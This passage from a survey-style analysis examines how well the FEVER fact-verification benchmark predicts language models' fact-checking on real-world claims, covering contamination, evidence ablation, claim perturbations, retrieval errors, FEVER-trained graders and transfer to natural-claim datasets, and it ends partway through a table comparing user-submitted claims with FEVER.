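Researchers can look for contamination by checking how well a model predicts the test text. *LatestEval* (2023) reports that models predicted the text of two reading tests, BoolQ and QuAC, about as well as older Wikipedia text and much better than new Wikipedia text. But both tests use Wikipedia passages, so the models may have been trained on the articles but not on the test questions.

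Another way to detect contamination is to hide part of a test item that nobody could work out from the rest, and ask the model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all filled in the hidden part correctly much more often on three older benchmarks than on newly generated questions. This suggests that contamination affects recent models too, but FEVER was not among the benchmarks. Researchers could check FEVER for contamination by writing new claims of similar difficulty about the same Wikipedia pages. If a model scored much lower on the new claims than on the originals, that would suggest it had memorized FEVER's claims.

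### Taking the evidence away

A model that can answer from memory may still use evidence when it has some. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. They gave each model a claim and a set of sentences, and asked it to label the claim and cite the sentences that justified the label. Then they deleted the cited sentences and asked again, and repeated this four times. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to NEI once nothing relevant is left.

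Their main measure, immediate sensitivity, is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses after the first deletion:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

Here a₀ is the accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ is the accuracy after one deletion, still judged by the claim's original label. GPT-4o mini began at 87.2% and had a sensitivity of 54.9%, so it still gave the original label to 0.451 × 87.2 = 39.3% of the claims after losing the sentences it had cited. The same calculation for the other models, and for the fourth deletion, gives:

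| Model | All sentences | After one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on FEVER | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

In the last two columns, a high figure usually means that the model kept its answer without good evidence. This is less certain after one deletion, because FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle a claim, not all of it. The page may state the same fact in another sentence, and a model that finds that sentence is right to keep its answer. This could explain why Gemini and Qwen kept some answers at first but dropped nearly all of them by the fourth deletion.

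Llama still gave the original label to more than a quarter of the claims after four deletions, which is harder to explain this way. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory. They found that as sentences were deleted, Llama's internal state became more like its state when it had no evidence. This is weak support, since a prompt with few sentences naturally resembles a prompt with none.

The Llama model trained on FEVER had the highest accuracy, but its answers changed by far the least when the evidence was removed. Its training data contained no "not enough info" (NEI) claims, so it was not trained to abstain. When Deng and colleagues added copies of the training claims with the evidence removed and NEI as the correct answer, this insensitivity to missing evidence almost disappeared and accuracy barely changed. The prompted models had lower FEVER scores than the model trained without these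 copies, but relied more on the evidence.

A model may fail to use evidence even when it is in the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the evidence at 11 different positions among irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article about llamas, and varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end. With evidence in the middle of the longest prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52% on FEVEROUS, ten points less than it scored with no evidence. Qwen3 32B's accuracy varied much less, and it scored at least 76% with the evidence in the middle.

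A test that gives the model a few annotated sentences would not detect this problem. In real use, however, the surrounding text would come from a search and mostly be on the same subject, so it may be harder to ignore than an article about llamas.

### Small changes in wording

People who submit claims to a chatbot make typing errors and phrase things in their own way, while FEVER's claims are short and tidy. Mamta and Cocarascu altered the claims in 16 ways and left the evidence alone. Some changes were minor, such as turning "did not" into "didn't" or writing numbers as words. Others were typing errors or disguised letters, as in "5candal is a M3xican band". Here are some of the results for BERT and for the best prompt for each of two other models:

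| Change to the claim | BERT, trained on FEVER | Mistral, with examples | Gemma, instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| Contractions | 81.4% | 81.9% | 75.7% |
| Contractions written out | 81.8% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Numbers as words | 81.6% | 81.8% | 74.7% |
| Typing error | 75.0% | 78.2% | 72.1% |
| Swapped letters | 71.9% | 74.6% | 70.4% |
| A quarter of letters disguised | 51.7% | 51.7% | 58.5% |

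BERT's lead disappears after even the smallest changes, but this may not show that it had learned FEVER's exact wording, because its scores for the three minor changes are suspiciously similar. Writing out contractions can't affect a claim that has none, yet it seems to have lowered BERT's score as much as the other two changes did. The altered test sets probably share some other difference from the original, so it is safer to compare them with one another. In that comparison, a typing error lowers BERT's score by about six points and the prompted models' scores by about two to four.

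Few people write whole claims with disguised letters, so scores on such claims are weak evidence about ordinary use. Typing errors are much more common, and the prompted models performed fairly well on claims containing them.

A model's answer to the same claim can also change with the examples in the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tested each FEVER claim with 50 prompts, each using a different random selection of the 16 examples. They measured ambiguity, the share of claims that received different answers from at least two of the prompts. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, ambiguity was 34%, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only 2.3 points because changes from right to wrong roughly balanced changes from wrong to right.

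A claim counts as ambiguous if just one of the 50 prompts produces a different answer, so this result doesn't mean that a third of the answers were random. But at most 66% of the claims received the same answer every time, so the model can't have been right with all 50 prompts on more than 66% of them, even though its average accuracy was 81.5%. A user sees one answer to one question, and the average overstates how often that answer would stay the same if the prompt changed.

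Searching for evidence can make this worse. In another experiment, Ganesh and colleagues automatically paraphrased the claims and searched Wikipedia with each version. For most claims, different paraphrases led to different documents. Their search tool matched words instead of meanings, so a modern search system might do better. They also didn't check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning.

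### Finding the evidence and judging it

A complete system's score doesn't show whether its errors came from the search or the judgement. Pavlíček and colleagues designed their experiment on 293 claims to separate the two kinds of error. The system searched for passages, selected up to eight, and gave them to Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model. Rules then checked the model's verdict and replaced it with NEI if the model had not properly justified it.

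These are the scores for each dataset with the small stores of annotated evidence and with the full collections:

| Dataset | Claims | Small store | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 100 | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 93 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 100 | 65.0% | 36.0% |

With the small stores, the search gave the model all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 claims wrong. In 56 of those cases the model had the complete evidence, so more searching would not have fixed the error.

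Some of the errors came from the rules. One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". Because of this mismatch, the rules changed the answer to NEI, which was also wrong.

Another rule required extra proof when a claim reported what somebody had said. Words such as "declared" triggered it, so it applied to a claim that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county by a certain date. The rules reduced the number of AVeriTeC claims the model got right from 71 to 65, but raised the number on FEVER from 80 to 81. A developer who tested them only on FEVER would have had no reason to remove them.

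The full collections lowered accuracy on both FEVER and AVeriTeC, but for different reasons. Across FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the system got 101 of the 128 supported and refuted claims right with either store, but its correct answers on the 65 NEI claims fell from 49 with the small stores to 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small stores had no passage about the subject of 39 NEI claims, which made it easy to see that evidence was missing. With all of Wikipedia available, the system usually found something relevant and judged the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether those verdicts were justified, and some may have been, since FEVER's NEI labels are unreliable.

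On AVeriTeC, the system's performance fell mostly on refuted claims, where it got 20 of 66 right, down from 42. The collection contained all the cited web pages for only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cited any, and even for those 39 the system rarely retrieved every page. This problem could not have shown up in a FEVER score, because all the evidence for FEVER claims is in the same copy of Wikipedia.

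The researchers also gave the same evidence to ten models from eight families. Nine of them scored between 80% and 85% on FEVER but between 48% and 72% on AVeriTeC. The best model on FEVER scored 60% on AVeriTeC, and the best on AVeriTeC scored 80% on FEVER. Small differences may be due to chance, because the test used only 100 claims from each dataset, and replies in the wrong format were counted as errors. Even so, FEVER was of little use for choosing among these nine models.

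Pavlíček and colleagues warn that they used all 293 claims while developing the system. They had also read its errors on the FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC claims when writing earlier rules, although they switched those rules off for the experiment. The scores therefore measure performance on claims the developers had already used. They also tested the system on 714 unused claims with all of Wikipedia available, and it scored 63.4% on FEVER and 52.4% on FEVER 2.0, close to the earlier results. They did not run this test on AVeriTeC.

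When the researchers repeated the full-collection test with the same settings, FEVER accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.0% and FEVER 2.0 accuracy fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. They don't know why, but this variation is a good reason not to read much into differences of four or five points.

### FEVER inside automatic graders

An evaluation that contains no FEVER claims may still depend on FEVER, because some of the models used as graders were trained partly on it. Researchers often use these graders to decide whether a source supports what a chatbot wrote, since chatbots write too much for people to check every sentence.

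AlignScore, for example, is a version of RoBERTa trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including fact verification (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). It splits the source into chunks and the chatbot's text into sentences, scores each sentence against the chunk that best supports it, and averages the scores.

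FEVER is also used to test graders. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of 11 such tests, counts FEVER's supported claims as consistent with the evidence and all others as inconsistent. It also includes VitaminC, part of which comes from FEVER. The grader AlignScore averages 86.2 out of 100 across the collection. When Wang and colleagues left out FEVER, VitaminC and a paraphrase dataset to show how AlignScore handled unfamiliar data, the average fell to 82.0. Including these three easier, familiar datasets thus raised the average by about four points.

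Wang and colleagues also built their own grader, LIM-RA, which starts from a model already trained on FEVER. Its average fell from 87.0 to 83.3 without the same three datasets.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes three graders with different training. One is AlignScore trained further on 14,000 machine-written examples, so it inherits whatever AlignScore learned from FEVER. The other two were trained on those examples and 21,000 more from ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models. Readers therefore can't tell from the name MiniCheck alone whether FEVER was part of a grader's training.

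FEVER's cues could affect a chatbot's score through a grader like this. If the grader had learned to treat "did not" as a sign that a sentence is false, it might mark down a chatbot for correctly writing that somebody did not win an election. The chatbot could then score worse than one that made the same number of errors but wrote fewer negative sentences.

Graders can react to superficial details. AlignScore gave a claim a rating of 0.98 out of 1 when it matched a source that puts the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 feet. When Wang and colleagues removed the comma from "2,000", the rating fell to 0.02. But they don't trace this error to FEVER, and none of these results measures how much FEVER's cues change a chatbot's reported factuality score. Researchers could measure this by training the same grader with and without FEVER, having both versions rate the same chatbot answers, and comparing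 their ratings with those of people who had read the sources.

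## Transfer tests: from constructed claims to claims people really made

Studies of whether FEVER "transfers" to natural claims are easy to misread because a dataset can be good for training models and still be a poor test of them. Some of these studies test whether training on FEVER makes a model better at judging natural claims. Others provide evidence on whether the models with the highest FEVER scores are also the best at judging natural claims.

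Suppose ten models learn to compare a claim with a source by training on FEVER, and all ten then score about 90% on it. The training has helped, but the scores are so similar that they give almost no basis for choosing a model for the public. FEVER scores might also rank a group of chatbots correctly even if training on FEVER would improve none of them.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

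Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, trained RoBERTa on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. They used eight datasets. Three of these came in two versions, one with selected sentences as evidence and one with longer passages, which brought the total to eleven. The model was always given the evidence, so the results don't measure how well it finds evidence.

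They scored the model with macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 across the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On a balanced test with three labels, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 17 out of 100.

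These are the scores on three datasets that Pan and colleagues class as natural, with sentences as evidence:

| Trained on | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 56.2 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| VitaminC | 50.6 | 44.4 | 22.0 |
| SciFact | 54.3 | 32.5 | 4.5 |
| Climate-FEVER | 39.4 | 62.5 | 8.5 |
| PubHealth | 42.0 | 24.2 | 72.1 |

On average, even the best model trained on another dataset scored 20.8% lower, in relative terms, than a model trained on the dataset being tested. Across the eight versions that have three labels, the average gap was about 16 points. The gap was 50 points on PubHealth, while on SciFact the model trained on another dataset did slightly better.

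Constructed claims were better training material than natural ones. Models trained on constructed claims lost 36.9% of the same-dataset score when tested on natural claims, while models trained on natural claims lost 56% when tested on other natural datasets. This is hard to explain if models learn only a list of giveaway phrases from FEVER.

Much of the advantage probably comes from training set size, since FEVER has about 145,000 training claims and SciFact has 868. When Pan and colleagues cut every training set to 800 claims, the advantage largely disappeared. Their published scores on the natural test sets then average about 22 for training on constructed claims and 21 for training on natural ones.

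But 800 claims were too few for the model to learn FEVER. After training on them with sentence evidence, it scored 16.7 on FEVER, the same score it would get by giving every claim the same label. The experiment therefore can't show whether constructed claims are less useful for training than natural ones.

FEVER was more useful as a first stage of training. When the researchers followed it with 150 SciFact claims, the SciFact score rose from 56.2 to 76.4. Those 150 claims alone gave 33.4, and the whole SciFact training set gave 54.3. On PubHealth, however, the two-stage model scored 40.9, slightly less than the 43.6 from training on 150 PubHealth claims without FEVER.

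### Why FEVER helped on SciFact but not on PubHealth

SciFact's own training set is so small that it is easy to beat. The model trained on it hardly learned to recognise refuted claims (F1 of 18). FEVER's score of 56.2 is only slightly higher than SciFact's 54.3, and neither is good.

Much of the models' difficulty with PubHealth seems to come from its labels. Only 4% of its claims are NEI, compared with 26% of FEVER's in this study. A model that answered NEI to every PubHealth claim would have an F1 of about 8 for that label and zero for the others. The models trained on other datasets averaged 8 for NEI, 5 for refuted and 21 for supported, so most of them probably answered NEI far too often. When Pan and colleagues removed NEI from both training and testing, the FEVER-trained model's PubHealth score rose to 58.3, though some of that rise comes from having only two labels.

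The researchers also trained a language model on FEVER to write claims, gave it PubHealth's evidence, and used the claims it wrote as training data. This raised the PubHealth score to 69.8, close to the 72.1 from PubHealth's own claims, even though people who checked a sample of such generated claims found that about 30% had the wrong label. The FEVER model therefore seems to have struggled more because of PubHealth's evidence and mix of labels than because annotators had invented FEVER's claims.

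SciFact may also be more like FEVER than the word "natural" suggests. In their survey of datasets, Glockner and colleagues class its false claims as generated because its makers derived them from true ones, so people may never have believed them. People really made the false claims in PubHealth and Climate-FEVER, and on both of these datasets the FEVER model did worse than a model trained on the dataset itself. Three datasets are too few to settle the matter, especially as they also differ in topic and evidence length.

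Models usually performed worst on refuted claims, whatever data they were trained on. On SciFact, models trained on other datasets averaged an F1 of 22 for refuted claims, compared with 47 for supported claims and 56 for NEI. This matters because a fact-checking tool's most harmful mistake is probably failing to recognise a false claim.

### Claims built from real people's confusion

In *FAVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2022) tried to match FEVER's size, starting from questions that people had typed into Google. Many of these questions are ambiguous. For example, someone who asks when the first *Fast and Furious* film was created may not realise that filming ended in 2000 and the film came out in 2001. Swapping the two answers produces the false but believable claim that filming took place in 2001.

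The team made about 26,000 claims from ambiguous questions this way. They made another 162,000 from ordinary questions, using a question-answering system's mistakes as the wrong answers. A language model turned each question and answer into a sentence. The result, FaVIQ, is still a set of constructed claims, since the public supplied only the questions.

The wording of these claims reveals little about whether they are true. A classifier that saw only the claim got 51% of the claims from ambiguous questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of model got 79% on FEVER without its "not enough info" claims. A system that was trained on FEVER and searched Wikipedia scored 90% on FEVER but only 56% on the claims from ambiguous questions. Training on FaVIQ instead raised the 56% to 65%.

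Park and colleagues then tested which dataset better prepares a model for professional fact-checking. They used SciFact and a set of claims from Snopes, a website that investigates rumours, and counted NEI claims as refuted:

| Training | Snopes | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common label every time) | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| FEVER | 61.6% | 70.0% |
| FaVIQ | 68.2% | 74.7% |
| The target dataset only | 80.6% | 62.0% |
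| FEVER, then the target dataset | 80.6% | 76.7% |
| FaVIQ, then the target dataset | 82.2% | 79.3% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 17 points over models trained on FEVER or on the target data. The 17-point gain is over training on SciFact alone (79.3% against 62.0%). Over equivalent models trained on FEVER, the gain is between 1.6 and 6.6 points, and it is smaller still when the FEVER training includes NEI claims.

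As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, training on FEVER helped a good deal on SciFact but little on claims people had really spread. On Snopes, the model trained only on FEVER did only 1.5 points better than always guessing the most common label. Adding FEVER to the Snopes training data made no difference.

The claims from ambiguous questions were especially useful for checking rumours. About 17,000 of them gave 66.3% on Snopes, compared with 63.1% for 141,000 claims from ordinary questions. On SciFact the larger set did better, with 73.3% against 68.7%. For checking rumours, it may therefore matter more that claims reflect real confusion than that there are many of them.

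### Rumours that no published source contradicts

Better training can't help a system find evidence that doesn't exist. Glockner and colleagues argue that evidence is often missing for new rumours, and their two examples show why FEVER doesn't measure this problem.

One of FEVER's claims is that Telemundo is an English-language network. A system can use the words of the claim to find the evidence, then refute the claim from that evidence alone, without knowing who made it or why.

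The rumour that half a million sharks could die for a COVID-19 vaccine is different. If it had been true, reliable news outlets would probably have reported it, but because it was false, nobody had a reason to write about it until a fact-checker did. The rumour depended on the assumption that COVID-19 vaccines contain squalene. A search might have shown that squalene comes from sharks, but this makes the rumour sound more plausible. Fact-checkers could refute it only by identifying the assumption.

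Glockner and colleagues use the term "source guarantee" for the missing assurance that the claim came from the evidence or that both describe the same event. For example, one rumour presented a Dutch protest against gas extraction as a protest against COVID-19 measures. An accurate report about the gas protest refutes the rumour only if the reader knows that both are about the same protest. A system that compares texts will not make that connection unless it already has some indication that the rumour is false.

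Under FEVER's rules, the right label for the shark rumour before the fact-check would be Not Enough Info (NEI). That label doesn't overstate the evidence, but it applies equally to a baseless rumour and a plausible claim that nobody has studied. A person deciding whether to get vaccinated would want to know which of these the claim was.

The argument applies best to systems that see only the claim and search a fixed collection. A chatbot with web access might find the original post, then identify and check its reasoning, as a journalist would. Glockner and colleagues, writing in 2022, tested only BERT.

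Tests on old rumours may instead be too easy, because once a fact-checker has published an article, a system can look up the verdict. Glockner and colleagues call this leaked evidence. They found it automatically for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC. They then checked 100 of the remaining claims by hand and found that 32 also had leaked evidence, while only five had evidence against the claim and no leak.

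The leaks had a large effect on scores. BERT, trained on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims, labelled 59% of them correctly when the evidence included a detected leak and 26% when it didn't. Further tests on the same claims, with leaked and unleaked evidence, confirmed that the model relied on the leaks. Finding an existing fact-check is fine in real use, but a score that depends on it is a poor guide to how a system will handle a rumour too new to have been fact-checked.

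### Competitions on real-world claims

AVeriTeC is the closest thing to a replacement for FEVER with natural claims. It contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with questions and answers that justify each verdict, according to *ClaimCheck*. To limit leaks, it uses evidence published before the claim, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) explains. FEVER's organisers have adopted it. *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025) lists competitions in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2024, followed by a second AVeriTeC competition in 2025.

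Like the FEVER score, the AVeriTeC score requires both a correct verdict and good enough evidence. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that 18 of the 21 entries beat the organisers' own system and that the winner scored 63%. The winner of the first FEVER competition scored almost the same, 64%, six years earlier, when language models were much weaker. The similar scores are only a rough sign that natural claims are harder, because the two contests judged evidence differently.

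In 2025 the winning score was 33%, but this doesn't mean systems got worse, because the organisers allowed only open models and wanted systems that were efficient and easy to reproduce. They also changed how they judged evidence, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025). Instead of measuring how closely the wording of a system's evidence matched that of the annotators, they now use a language model to judge how much of the annotators' evidence the system recovered.

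*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), which describes the winning system, gives both scores for five entries on the same 1,000 new claims:

| System | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 41% | 33% |
| HUMANE | 45% | 27% |
| yellow flash | 16% | 25% |
| FZIGOT | 46% | 24% |
| EFC | 49% | 20% |

Of the five systems, the one that ranks best by the old score ranks worst by the new one, although the claims and the systems' answers are the same. If a system did well on FEVER and badly on AVeriTeC, differences in how the two tests judge evidence could be part of the reason.

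### Finding evidence for claims from a working product

A few datasets start from what people typed into a fact-checking product. *FactIR* (V and Setty, 2025) uses 100 claims, dating from 2021 to 2023, from the logs of Factiverse, a company that sells such a tool. About 70 concern politics, the economy or health, and 40 involve statistics. For each claim, users had marked which of the documents the tool found were relevant.

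FactIR tests only the search for evidence, so it doesn't measure how often a system would reach the right verdict. V and Setty measured the share of relevant documents that appear among the first ten results (recall). The best method they tested found 48%, compared with 42% for BM25, a long-established method that matches keywords, and 36% for DPR, which uses a neural network to match meanings.

On FEVER, Park and colleagues had found that 90% of verdicts were correct with DPR, compared with 87% with a search method closely related to BM25. A developer who chose a method by its FEVER result might therefore have picked the worse one for Factiverse's users. The comparison isn't exact, because Park and colleagues measured verdicts and trained DPR for the task, while V and Setty used a ready-made version.

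### Matching PolitiFact's verdicts

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information" (NEI). On a common set of 6,137 claims, standard models without search had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

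This result is less bad than it sounds, because the six ratings make the task much harder than deciding whether a claim is true. A model that rates a "false" claim "pants on fire" gets no credit, though a reader would learn much the same from either rating. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right almost 70% of the time when the ratings were reduced to true and false.

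Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Two Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. Reasoning models gained only 0.06 on average. The GPT models' improvement is hard to interpret because 44% to 46% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim and may simply have repeated its verdict.

GPT-4o got the highest score, 0.90, when it was given summaries of PolitiFact articles from a special database. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results for 96% of claims. The model therefore mainly had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy its verdict.

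The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives the average gain in accuracy from these summaries as 233%. It also repeats the researchers' conclusion that models are limited by their access to information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, since a model given the verdict has little reasoning to do. A better test would supply the documents that PolitiFact's journalists used, but not their conclusions.

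The result is still useful to anyone building a tool for claims that somebody has already checked, because looking up the answer is sensible for such claims.

### New claims and web search

Models do worse on claims that are too recent for their training data. In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on claims from before 2024 and on the newest claims, from around 2025. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 70 on the older claims to 49 on the newest, where its answers were no more accurate than guesses. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more recent model, fell only from 73 to 64. FEVER can't measure this weakness in any current model because it relies on a 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

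Web search raised GPT-4o's overall score from 65 to 84, but the true gain is probably smaller. To save money, Yang and colleagues tried search only on claims the model had first got wrong, so search could correct mistakes but never introduce new ones.

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing models on the same claims with and without search. The claims come from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. A note becomes public once enough contributors with different viewpoints have rated it helpful. The dataset has 15,992 political and financial claims in five languages, all from notes written in 2025.

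People on X made the original assertions, but GPT-5.5 wrote the test claims. It made each claim checkable without the post, which removes much of the vagueness and missing context that a deployed system has to handle. It labelled a claim false if the note corrected it and true if the note supported it. Some of the true claims may therefore be restated corrections that perhaps nobody ever doubted. Training a classifier on the claims alone would show whether this makes the labels predictable from the wording.

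Singh and colleagues tested ten models on 3,578 of the later claims. Three of them had web search:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Every model with search had a higher macro-F1 score than every model without it. The ranking also changed: Gemini led Grok by 14 points when both answered directly, but trailed it by almost six when both could search. Anyone using the first column to choose a system for the public would have chosen the wrong one for this task.

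The scores with search may be somewhat inflated, because the models could have found later coverage of the same corrections. But when the researchers judged a sample independently, they agreed with only 90.3% of the labels, so even an excellent fact-checker might not score much above 90.

Averages also hide large differences between groups of users. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 84 on Japanese claims about finance and 59 on French ones. FEVER is entirely in English, so it can't measure differences between languages.

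### Whether the best models stay the best

None of these studies reports a correlation between models' rankings on FEVER and on natural claims. The study by Pavlíček and colleagues comes close, because it used claims from both FEVER and AVeriTeC.

RealFactBench allows a rough substitute. It divides its 6,000 or so claims into settled facts, rumours and reports of events. The settled facts cover things like science, history and geography, which makes them the most similar to FEVER, although they come from other datasets. Without search, the seven models had these macro-F1 scores:

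| Model | Settled facts | Rumours | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.2 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 56.3 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.6 | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3 | 55.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.4 | 52.9 | 48.3 |
| Moonshot-V1 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 52.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

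ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For settled facts and events, the squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/336, or about 0.46. Claude comes first on both, but Moonshot is last on settled facts and third on events.

With only seven models, a correlation of 0.46 could easily be due to chance, and the true relationship might be much stronger or absent. The models' scores on settled facts are also within six points of one another, so small errors could change their order. Adding very weak models would probably raise the correlation, because they would do badly on everything, but the higher figure would be little help to someone choosing between two good chatbots.

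A proper study would test a few dozen current models on FEVER and on recent claims people really made, using the same search tools and the same method of judging answers. It would also report how well FEVER distinguishes between models of similar ability, since those are the models developers and users have to choose between.

### Who chose the claims

Even a high correlation between FEVER and these datasets wouldn't prove that FEVER predicts how models handle the public's requests. Professional fact-checkers selected most of the natural claims, partly for how prominent and harmful they were. Glockner and colleagues found that in a collection of 20,274 PolitiFact checks, the share of false claims had grown since 2016 and fewer than 10% of claims from 2021 were correct.

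Community Notes has a similar bias, because volunteers write notes about posts they think are misleading. Factiverse's logs record real use of a deployed tool, but V and Setty kept only claims from fact-checkers and people with a background in journalism. FaVIQ starts with ordinary people's searches, but those people wanted information and hadn't necessarily heard a claim they doubted.

Users may submit private worries and minor facts that no editor would think worth an article, and much of what they submit may be true. A system that had learned to label most claims false could match most of PolitiFact's recent verdicts and still reject many of its users' true statements.

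## A study of what people ask a fact-checking tool, compared with FEVER

Ghafouri and colleagues studied what the public wants checked by paying people to type claims they were unsure about into a fact-checking tool, then comparing those claims with a sample from FEVER. About 63% of the FEVER claims concern entertainment and similar subjects, compared with 16% of the users' claims. A language model also classified the users' claims as impossible to check far more often than the FEVER claims.

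Researchers know more about which falsehoods circulate than about which claims people want checked. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) describes research on the latter as relatively scant, partly because major platforms long gave users no way to request a check. Ghafouri and colleagues say their study provides the first large-scale evidence on the question. It is large for a study of recruited participants, but much smaller than the set of 1,555,275 requests to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity that *Fact-check?* (2026) mentions.

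### The tool and the people who used it

The participants used Veracity, an open-source tool built mainly by researchers in Montreal. According to *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025), a user enters a claim, and a language model decides whether to search the web. The tool then displays an explanation, the sources with their credibility ratings, and a reliability score from 0% (completely unreliable or false) to 100% (completely reliable or true). The language model generates the score directly, without a formula, after summarizing what it found, according to Veracity AI's *How the AI works*.

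IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026) reports that Veracity is now open to the public, runs on Meta's Llama 3.3, and joined the resources available to Canadian senators in May 2026. The tool's score can vary slightly when somebody submits the same claim twice, and it has trouble with claims that depend on a date but don't give one.

Ghafouri and colleagues recruited 1,025 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. As an attention check, they told participants to ignore a statement and select both "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree", and excluded anyone who didn't. The final sample was 457 people, who submitted 2,473 claims in English, or about 5.4 each.

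Losing 55% of the participants is unusual. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, almost all the Prolific participants passed at least two of three attention checks. A single odd instruction is probably easier to miss, and the fact-checking paper doesn't say whether all 568 missing people failed it. But people who follow odd instructions carefully may also choose their claims more carefully than most of the public.

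The people who remained ranged from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, with 200 on the liberal side, 141 on the conservative side and 88 moderates. A little over half had at least a bachelor's degree.

The bigger problem is that the researchers asked participants for claims. Someone who opens a fact-checking tool on their own has usually just come across something doubtful, but a paid participant has to think of several doubtful things in one sitting, and by the fifth may be offering half-remembered trivia or a trick question to test the tool. The researchers also asked for statements, and the tool checks that it can read the input as one, so the study can't show how often people would rather ask a question or paste in a whole article.

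Some participants may have asked a chatbot for their five uncertain claims, and an attention check may not catch this. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's survey answers with answers written by language models, and found that the models' answers covered different themes and were more similar to one another. For example, 30% of the people wanted drone operators to delete their data, but only 11% of the models' answers mentioned this.

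### How a model sorted the claims

Ghafouri and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to label every claim on five dimensions: its subject area (domain), the form of the statement, how far evidence could settle it, what it is about, and the time it refers to. They then ran the same prompts on 2,500 randomly chosen FEVER claims. These are the full results:

| Dimension | Category | Users | FEVER |
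|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Lifestyle, entertainment and miscellaneous | 16.1% | 63.2% |
| | Science and technology | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| | Politics and government | 18.6% | 7.2% |
| | Health and medicine | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| | Society and culture | 12.8% | 19.8% |
| | Environment and climate | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| | Economy and business | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| Form | Descriptive | 72.1% | 95.9% |
| | Causal | 11.8% | 1.4% |
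| | Statistical | 11.5% | 2.8% |
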